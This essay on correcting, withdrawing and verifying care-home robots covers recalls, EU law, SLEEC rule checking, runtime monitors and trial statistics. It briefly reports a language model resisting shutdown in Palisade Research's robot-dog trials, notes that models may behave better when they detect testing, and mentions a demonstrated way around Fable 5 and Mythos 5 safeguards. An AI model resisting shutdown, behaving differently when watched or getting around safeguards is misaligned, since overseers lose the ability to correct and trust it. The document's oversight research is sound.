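A week without complaints is weak evidence. Suppose the home requires fewer than one unannounced entry per 1,000 visits. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the robot would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 visits without a failure ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). The home therefore needs about 3,000 visits without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower, which takes 25 days at 120 visits a day. If the robot fails once, the total rises to about 4,700 visits.

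The calculation assumes that the visits are independent and resemble future ones. The home would learn little about visits at three in the morning from three thousand visits to the same forty doors at noon. Residents also shouldn't have to be test subjects, so the robot could start in empty rooms and then visit residents who have agreed to take part, with a carer beside it. A runtime monitor could hold the robot at each threshold and count how often it tried to go in too early, so that the home would learn the failure rate without exposing anyone to the failures.

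How low the rate has to be is a moral question. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Cogley discusses, treat autonomous weapons as engineered products, like bridges. Nobody is to blame when a bridge properly built for a 500-year rain fails in a 1,000-year rain. They would permit an autonomous weapon if it endangered noncombatants less than an all-human army would, and if the risk was as low as technology allowed. The comparison with people is too lenient on its own. If hurried carers enter without knocking on 30% of visits, a robot that did so on 25% would pass. The requirement of the lowest feasible risk matters more in the care home, since a robot hurries only if its designers scored it for speed.

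Cogley objects that meeting a risk target doesn't settle every moral question. Even if a battalion were better trained than any before it, a soldier in it who committed a war crime would still deserve blame. Similarly, a resident can accept that the robot fails only once in 1,000 visits and still be owed an explanation when it fails on a visit to her.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is an example of conditional return. In ordering the withdrawal, the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic contested the order, arguing that the method was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, 19 days after the order. According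 to Perez, current law almost entirely neglects this sequence. The case is a good model for the timing of a return but a limited one for the evidence needed, because blocking a known method doesn't reveal how many others exist. Similarly, a robot that now knocks at a door it once barged through hasn't shown that it will behave well in other situations.

### Why one fault concerns every copy

A supplier may load the same network into hundreds of robots, and each will tend to do the same thing in the same situation. If one robot walks in on a resident, there is reason to suspect the others, whereas a human carer who does so gives her manager little reason to suspect carers in other towns.

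Suppose a supplier has leased out 500 robots, each making 120 visits a day, and a fault occurs once in 10,000 visits. A home with one robot would see the fault about once every 83 days and might well dismiss it as a fluke, but across all the robots it would happen six times a day. Only somebody who collects reports from every home could see the pattern, so homes should have to report incidents to a body that pools them, preferably not just to the supplier.

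Some faults, such as a worn wheel, a wrong map or bad habits learned on site, may affect only one robot. Engineers can often find out whether a fault is shared by feeding the recording of the incident to other copies and checking what each would have done. If they all make the same mistake, the fault is in the model they share.

The supplier then has to decide how much to restrict while it looks for a repair. Suspending 500 robots over one rude entry would delay lunch for thousands of people. A proportionate response would be to suspend the robot involved and stop all the others from opening bedroom doors. After an injury, the whole fleet should probably stop until the engineers have ruled out a shared cause. Retirement has to follow the same logic, since scrapping one robot doesn't fix a fault that the other 499 share.

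### Permits, recalls and bans

Perez separates four questions about any power to stop a machine: what people can technically stop, who has the authority, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Public bodies have answered them very differently.

In 2023, California took a whole fleet of driverless taxis off the road. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found the cars unsafe for public roads and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said the company had first shown them a video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise maintained that it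 had shown them the full video.

In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, since any of them might have made the same manoeuvre. The company never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The technical fault was probably fixable, but the dispute over the video did at least as much damage, because a regulator that relies on a company's recordings has to trust the company before letting its cars back on the road.

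A recall can also leave every machine in service. In December 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year, and the federal road-safety agency had opened an investigation in October. Waymo had sent out the corrected software by mid-November, before it filed the recall, and no car had to visit a garage.

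The district reported more violations after the correction. It had asked Waymo to keep the cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day until the problem was solved, but Waymo kept them running. In Perez's terms, the district had the knowledge but lacked the authority, which belonged to a federal agency that was still investigating. Narrowing the cars' permission to exclude driving near schools at those hours would have burdened Waymo little and closely matched the fault. The case is a strong argument for letting the people who see a fault order the mildest restriction themselves.

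San Francisco restricted delivery robots before they had caused much harm. In May 2017 Norman Yee, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed banning them from the pavements. In December the board settled on a permit scheme that allowed three robots per company and nine in the whole city, only on quiet streets and with a person close by. The supervisors acted mainly out of concern for pedestrians, especially elderly and disabled people. The delivery company Postmates obtained the first permit in 2019. A limit of nine robots makes it hard to run a business, but the scheme put the burden of proof on the companies, whereas in Austin the district had to collect the evidence from cameras on its own buses.

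A care home can act faster than any of these authorities because the robot works on its premises. The manager can bar it from the bedrooms within minutes, provided she doesn't need the supplier's permission.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to make such systems stoppable. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk. This duty would fall on the care home as well as the supplier, but only if the law classed the robot as high-risk, which isn't certain for a machine that carries trays.

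These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers ordinary robots sooner, from January 2027. Machines whose behaviour evolves after delivery must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. A supervisor must also be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. These rules come close to a legal duty of correctability, but they cover safety and not manners, so a robot that quietly enters a room while a resident is dressing might still comply fully.

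*The Law of Stop* surveys forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and finds binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation may resume. No American law specific to AI lets an authority halt a running system, though a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Korea's emergency shutdown operates only when an agency requests it. Perez criticises the AI Act for leaving open who may order a suspension and on what evidence. This is slightly harsh, since the Act does let national authorities order a dangerous system off the market, but it says little about how a withdrawn system could qualify to return.

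Perez's own proposal has two layers. The first, meant to reduce risk, would require companies to maintain a working way to stop an AI agent at every point where somebody could halt it. It would also give public authorities emergency power over the infrastructure the agent runs on, and give regulators and independent evaluators a right to the evidence. The second layer prepares for stops that fail, come too late or halt only part of a system. It would provide redundant channels and measures to contain and repair the harm.

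Perez had mainly software agents in mind, but the right to evidence would have helped in the Cruise case, and the duty to maintain several stopping points suits a robot that depends on a remote server. For a care home, the proposal mostly adds rules for what happens after a robot is stopped. The home could write the same terms into its lease for the robot without waiting for legislation.

### Why withdrawal is difficult

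For *The Law of Stop*, two language models coded some 1,400 reported AI incidents. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 that Perez retained, nobody stopped the harmful system. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the authority to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and the technical means in cases involving vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or autonomously. These figures describe reported incidents as interpreted by two language models, so they aren't a failure rate for robots in general. They still suggest that a robot's owner should check that people have the technical means to stop it before worrying about the rules for doing so.

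Often only the maker can change a robot's software or settings. The care home can cut the robot's power, but perhaps only the supplier can restore an old version or bar the robot from a floor, and the supplier's engineers may be unavailable at night. The supplier may also go out of business or lose interest, as General Motors did, and then nobody can retrain the robot. A lease should therefore give the home its own controls for narrowing the robot's tasks and suspending it, and a stored copy of the last version that worked. The home doesn't need to be able to loosen the supplier's safety restrictions. The supplier shouldn't be able to remotely restart a robot that the home has suspended.

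Dependence is harder to fix by contract. If each delivery would take a carer five minutes, 120 deliveries come to ten hours of work a day. A home that has cut those hours from its rota can't replace them by supper time, and its manager will be tempted to interpret the next complaint in the robot's favour. One remedy is to run a day each month without the robot and record how late the meals are. Another is to make the supplier pay for temporary staff during a suspension. This gives the supplier a reason to prevent faults but also to dispute them, so the home shouldn't let the supplier decide whether a fault occurred.

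Some residents will lose help they value when the home withdraws the robot. A man with a tremor may like having a machine bring him water at night because he doesn't have to call anybody. He would lose that through no fault of his own, as did the users who lost Fable 5 because of an order about foreign nationals. Perez argues that any scheme should weigh the risk of stopping too much alongside the risk of stopping too little. The home can do this by removing only the task that went wrong, and by asking the residents before it retires the robot for good.

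It also needs another way to bring the water, such as a carer with a trolley. A spare robot from the same supplier wouldn't be enough, because a fault in the model they share would take both robots out of service at the same time.

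## Specifying and verifying that a robot stays responsive

A supplier that wants its robot allowed back in the bedrooms will tell the home that the robot now stops on request, knocks before entering and has learned from the complaint. The home can check these claims only if it has agreed with the supplier on what counts as a stop, a knock and a repeat of the fault, and on how quickly the robot must respond.

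### Three requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how events follow one another. Two of its operators are enough here: $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment from now on" and can carry a time limit. A requirement for stopping might be

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{stop requested} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 0.5\,\text{s}}\ \text{safe state})$$

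The robot must reach a safe state within half a second of any stop request. The care-home robot would fail this requirement because, at 1.2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², it takes 0.7 seconds to halt. The home could limit the robot's speed to 0.8 metres per second, which would reduce the stopping time to exactly half a second, or accept a longer time limit. A robot carrying a patient needs a separate time limit for each phase of the transfer.

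A robot that nobody ever asks to stop also satisfies the formula, so the robot that drifted into the back corridor would pass. The home therefore needs another requirement, such as allowing the robot to move only while its remote-stop link is working.

The second requirement concerns bedrooms:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{enters bedroom} \rightarrow \text{knocked} \lor \text{emergency})$$

The robot never enters a bedroom unless it has knocked or there is an emergency. "Knocked" has to mean at this door and on this visit, or one knock on Monday would allow it to enter for the rest of the week.

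The third requirement covers learning. If $v$ is a violation and $c$ the context in which it happened, then

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{authorised correction of } v \text{ in } c \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg(v \text{ in } c)\big)$$

After an authorised person corrects a violation in context $c$, the robot must never repeat it in that context. How strict this requirement is depends on how broadly $c$ is defined. Almost any robot will pass if $c$ is "room 12 at 8.05 on a Tuesday", but if $c$ is "every closed door", a robot that rightly doesn't knock at the linen cupboard will fail. Whoever approves the correction should therefore write the context down. Retraining takes time, so a runtime monitor has to enforce the rule until the new network is ready.

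This notation can express only part of removability. A formula can require a robot to leave a floor within five minutes of being barred from it. But whether the home can serve supper without the robot depends on the staff rota, and the home can test that only on its monthly day without the robot.

No number of successful runs can prove that a robot meets one of these requirements, because a single violation would disprove it and the next run might contain one. People have to either prove it from the robot's design or accept statistical evidence.

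### Writing rules with exceptions

Nurses, lawyers and residents know what the rules should be, but few of them write temporal logic. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, present a more readable language for what they call SLEEC rules, after the initials of those five kinds of requirement. Each rule has a trigger and a response, often with a time limit, and exceptions begin with "unless". Names with a capital letter are events, such as a knock. Names with a small letter are measures, which the robot can read at any time, such as whether there is an emergency. A first attempt at the care home's knocking rule might look like this:

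```
K1  when ReachDoor then Knock within 5 seconds
      unless emergencyInside then OpenDoor within 5 seconds
K2  when Knock then not OpenDoor within 30 seconds
K3  when AlarmInside then OpenDoor within 5 seconds
```

Under K1, the robot knocks when it reaches a bedroom door, or opens the door if there is already an emergency inside. K2 bans the robot from opening the door for half a minute so that the resident can answer, and K3 covers an alarm that starts later. If a rule has several exceptions, the last one that holds determines the response. A ban such as K2 must have a time limit, because otherwise it would permanently stop the robot from opening the door.

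K2 and K3 conflict, although each rule looks sensible on its own. Suppose the robot knocks and an alarm sounds three seconds later. K3 requires it to open the door by the eighth second, but K2 forbids that until the thirtieth.

Getir Yaman and colleagues' software finds such conflicts automatically. It translates each rule into a process, a formal description of all the sequences of events that the rule allows. It then runs two processes side by side and searches for a point where they allow nothing to happen, or nothing except the passing of time. In one of their examples, a firefighting drone with a critical battery must fly home within a minute, but it must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The software found that if the alarm sounded 13 seconds after the battery warning, the drone could not obey both rules 47 seconds later.

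Adding "unless emergencyInside" to K2 wouldn't repair the care home's rules. The robot reads the measures when the trigger occurs, and there was no emergency when it knocked. A better repair replaces the long ban with short ones that the robot renews:

```
K2  when CheckForAnswer and not answered
      then not OpenDoor within 4 seconds
      unless emergencyInside
```

The robot checks for an answer right after knocking and again each time a ban runs out. It therefore always starts responding to an alarm within four seconds, which leaves one second to open the door. A resident who calls "Come in" also no longer has to wait half a minute.

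The software also looks for redundant rules, which forbid only what another rule already forbids. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that analyses a whole rule set at once and can also detect when the rules still permit something undesirable. The care home's rules permit the robot to open the door after a resident says "Just a minute!", because that counts as an answer. If the home had listed this as a concern, such a tool could show that no rule prevents it. The home could then replace "answered" with "invited", provided the robot's speech software can tell an invitation from a refusal.

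*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case for a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but forbids the call for four minutes if the person doesn't agree to it. Another requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the person doesn't agree and a smoke alarm goes off one minute after the fall, the robot must call by the third minute but may not call until the fourth. Analysing the whole rule set revealed a worse fault. The rules blocked the call when the person was unconscious and therefore couldn't agree to it.

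Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to one minute and applied it only to people who respond when the robot speaks to them. This makes the rules consistent, but it weakens the person's refusal, because after a minute no rule stops the robot from calling. Keeping the longer ban and giving smoke alarms priority over it would respect the refusal better. A checker can show that two rules conflict, but people have to decide which should take priority.

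Getir Yaman and colleagues tested their method on rules for the drone and for a robot that helps people dress. Five specialists in law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote most of the rules.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repair | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the robot's design | 2 | 5 |
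| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The specialists agreed that every conflict was real. Some had a mundane cause, such as two people using different names for the same ability. The researchers checked few rules against the designs because the others involved abilities that the modelled machines lacked. A missing ability is harmless if the rule's trigger depends on it, because the rule then never applies, but if the required response depends on it, the robot can't comply. For example, a robot that can't knock will break K1 at every door, however good its software is.

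The people who write the rules also need to understand what the checker finds, but it reports a conflict as a long list of events and clock ticks, which is hard to interpret without technical training. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) proposes having a language model explain the list. The model's explanation could be wrong, so the home should also have somebody act out the sequence at a real door.

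### Checking the decision layer

Even if a robot's rules are consistent, the robot can break them. Model checking searches every state a design can reach for one that breaks a requirement. It suits robots with a separate decision layer, a program that receives facts such as "at a bedroom door" and picks the next step. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues used it to verify that a decision layer with explicit beliefs, goals and plans always chose the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

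Suppose the care-home robot's decision layer tracks five yes-or-no facts and has five modes: travelling, waiting, entering, delivering and stopped. That makes at most $2^5 \times 5 = 160$ states, which a computer can explore almost instantly. The checker might find a case where the robot knocks at room 12, a carer calls it away before anyone answers, and it comes back twenty minutes later and goes straight in because the program never reset "knocked" to "no". Testers could watch hundreds of ordinary visits without seeing this error.

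Calinescu and colleagues give an example of checking a more realistic design, in which engineers had let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The checker found a case in which somebody fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot took five minutes to call for help instead of the permitted four.

Even small designs can become hard to check when they involve time, because the measures can change at every tick of the clock, which multiplies the possible histories. Getir Yaman and colleagues checked the dressing robot's design in under 15 minutes. But when they made every deadline in its rules eight times longer, the search for redundant rules didn't finish within six hours.

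A large learned controller has far too many possible inputs for this method to check. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, each from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has about 2.2 million digits. The requirement is also hard to state, since nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a resident is half dressed. Checking the decision layer therefore shows only that the robot chooses correctly if its camera software reports the facts correctly. Many vision-language-action models have no such layer, so engineers who want to check one have to build it first.

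### What no proof can cover

Nayebi, who proposed ranking obedience above the task, also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. His proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other computer program eventually finishes running. A program that could judge all such agents could also tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Faster computers would help with checking large designs, but they wouldn't remove this limit.

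The theorem still allows proofs about particular machines. For example, engineers can fully check a stop button whose contacts have only four combinations. Nayebi lists three ways to proceed: restrict agents to kinds that people can check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi considers the first unlikely in practice. A care home is better placed than most to insist on at least part of that restriction, because it can refuse to lease a robot whose stop circuit and decision layer nobody has checked.

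Nayebi proves that checking also becomes tractable if it covers only a fixed number of steps. But the proof requires a description of the agent and its environment that a computer can process, and nobody has such a description of forty residents.

Nayebi's guarantee for robots with ranked objectives weakens very quickly as the number of steps grows. It depends on the discount $\gamma$, which is how much the next step counts compared with the present one. The theorem assumes that the safety margins between the objectives exceed a certain threshold. The smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, $\alpha_4$, and the threshold is always more than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the assumption can hold only if $\gamma$ is below $1/9$. The limit on the chance of a failure over $T$ steps then includes the factor

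$$\frac{\gamma^{-T} - 1}{\gamma^{-1} - 1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, this factor is 1 for one step, 111 for three steps and about 1.1 billion for ten. The limit describes the worst case, and a real robot might do much better. But the theorem gives no useful assurance about a lunch round, which takes thousands of steps. Nayebi describes extending the approach to robots' continuous movements as ongoing work.

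### Monitors that can take over

Engineers can prove that a robot will follow stated rules even if an unverified neural network normally controls it, provided that a simpler controller can always take over. A runtime monitor repeatedly checks whether the robot is close to breaking a rule. If it is, the monitor switches control to this fallback controller, which might only brake and hold still. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and assume that the network might do anything.

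In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to enforce SLEEC rules while a robot runs. In their scenario, a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes exercise and follow a diet. Under one of its nine rules, the robot shows a resting patient the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if it has already done that, it asks for their input. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

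The software chose the right response in all 750 test cases, taking 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. However, the researchers used a small wheeled robot in place of the humanoid and fed it simulated conditions instead of using its sensors. The results therefore show that the software applied the rules correctly, but not that a robot could recognise when a patient was in pain.

The delay matters because the fallback needs enough distance to stop the robot. At 1.2 metres per second, the care-home robot takes 48 centimetres to stop, and it would travel another 12 centimetres during a delay of 104 milliseconds. The monitor would therefore have to intervene about 60 centimetres before the threshold. In De Sanctis and colleagues' tests, the time needed to process the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so a home that added a rule after every complaint would eventually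 have to slow the robot down or make the monitor intervene farther from the threshold.

De Sanctis and colleagues also designed the software so that people can replace the rules while it is running. If a resident corrects the robot, a new rule could protect her within five minutes. The home should still run the conflict check first, because a hurried rule about privacy could block the response to an alarm.

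Some monitors for learned controllers work without written rules. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that look for states people have labelled as failures, that look for situations unlike the training data, or that get feedback from a large vision-language model. Some also predict where the robot is heading, so they can detect an error before it happens. A monitor that only looks for unfamiliar situations won't catch a robot entering a room rudely, for the same reason that ThriftyDAgger wouldn't ask for help at a bedroom door, so the home needs a monitor with a rule about knocking.

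Recent projects have tried to make such rules work with networks that take in images. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies temporal logic to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent what it perceives. This could help with conditions that are easier to show in pictures than to define, such as a resident being undressed. *Pre-VLA* (2026) proposes pre-emptive checks for vision-language-action models. Such checks matter most for actions that a robot can't undo. The paper cites RoboSafe (2025), which guards AI-run robots with safety rules written as executable logic.

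*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) offers a lightweight alternative based on probes, small models that extract information from a larger network's internal signals. It cites a 2025 study, co-written by Matthias Scheutz, that probed a vision-language-action model for symbolic states, the kind of facts a decision layer uses. If a probe could reliably detect "somebody has answered", the knocking rules could apply to a robot with no decision layer. Because the probe has to be trained, engineers also have to measure how often it is wrong.

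*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) specifies the task itself in temporal logic, so the robot receives a formula instead of a sentence. A formula for "knock, wait for an invitation, then go in" would remove some ambiguity, but the network could fail to follow it, so the robot would still need a monitor.

### Records that people can check

A monitor can also keep a log, so people can check the requirements afterwards. For each decision, the log should include the time, the facts the robot's software reported, the rule that applied, the action, the controller in charge and the software version. For a correction, it should also include who gave it, who approved it and the context they wrote down. With these records, the home could test all three formulas overnight against a month of visits.

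Checking recorded runs in this way is called offline runtime verification. *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (2020) found that it can also reveal mistakes in the requirements, because translating a safety document into a formal model exposed an error in the document.

Software can check whether the robot met a requirement and measure by what margin. If its slowest stop took 0.41 seconds in March, 0.45 in April and 0.49 in May, it met the requirement each month, but its brakes probably need attention before June.

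A log's accuracy depends on its sources. If the robot records a knock whenever it sends the command to knock, the log will show a knock even if the arm stops short of the door. A microphone in the corridor would give independent evidence. The monitor should write the log to storage that the learned controller can't change. It should store facts such as "occupant present" instead of video of residents in their bedrooms.

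### What trials can establish

Trials test the whole robot, including the cameras and brakes that a proof about its decision layer assumes will work. Their results are often less precise than they look. In Palisade Research's robot-dog test, the language model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials, which gives a 95 per cent interval for the true rate of about 11 to 60 per cent. It resisted in 52 of 100 simulated trials, which gives a narrower interval of about 42 to 62 per cent. The intervals overlap, so the trials don't establish that the physical robot resisted less often than the simulated one.

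After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The home therefore needs about 3,000 visits without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. After 300 successful stops, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

A 1 per cent failure rate is poor for stop requests. If people in a home stop the robot five times a day, it could ignore one request every three weeks. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is realistic only in simulation. This is a good reason to give the robot a stop circuit that engineers can check completely, and to save the trials for behaviour they can't prove correct.

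If a robot always responds to a given situation in the same way, testing ten situations thirty times each reveals no more than testing each one once. If the robot passes all ten, its failure rate across situations could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

Successful stops in corridors do not show whether the robot would stop while entering a lift, and a language model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Testers can reduce both problems by drawing situations at random from logs of ordinary days, then adding rare ones, such as a stop in a lift doorway or a knock during a power cut.

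Simulation and physical trials work best together. A simulator can run a million stops and show where the robot comes closest to failing. Testers can then use their few hundred trials on those cases, where a wet floor or a slow radio link might be enough to make the robot fail.

### When the robot keeps learning

Trial results apply to the version of the robot that people tested. Robots in AgiBot's fleet system can receive new weights within seconds, but 300 stop trials at two minutes each take ten hours. A robot that updates this often will always be running a version that nobody has tested.

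Calinescu and colleagues list as an open problem how to let an agent adapt to new norms while it is working and still keep the formal guarantees from its development. Until somebody solves it, the supplier can keep the network fixed while the robot is in service, collect corrections, and release a new version every month or so after testing it. Urgent restrictions can go into the monitor in the meantime. What people then have to repeat depends on what has changed:

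| Change | What should still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the monitor | Tests of the stop circuit | The conflict check, model checking, and a replay of logged visits under the new rule |
| The network's weights | Proofs about the monitor and fallback, if they assumed nothing about the network | Trials of stopping, knocking and older skills |
| The cameras or their software | Tests of the stop button | Trials of every measure the rules use, such as "emergencyInside" |
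| Speed, load or brakes | The conflict check | Stopping times, and the point where the monitor intervenes |
| The building or its residents | Tests of the stop circuit | The search for local norms, and trials at the new doors |

The second row is a strong argument for monitors. A proof that allows for any behavior by the network would still hold after retraining, as long as the network couldn't alter the monitor, whereas one that relied on the network usually slowing down near doors would no longer hold after the next update.

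The supplier should also turn every authorised correction into a permanent test. For the first resident's complaint, the test could have a volunteer behind a closed door call "Just a minute!" while a tray of food goes cold. Every new version would have to pass by waiting outside before it was allowed near the resident's door.
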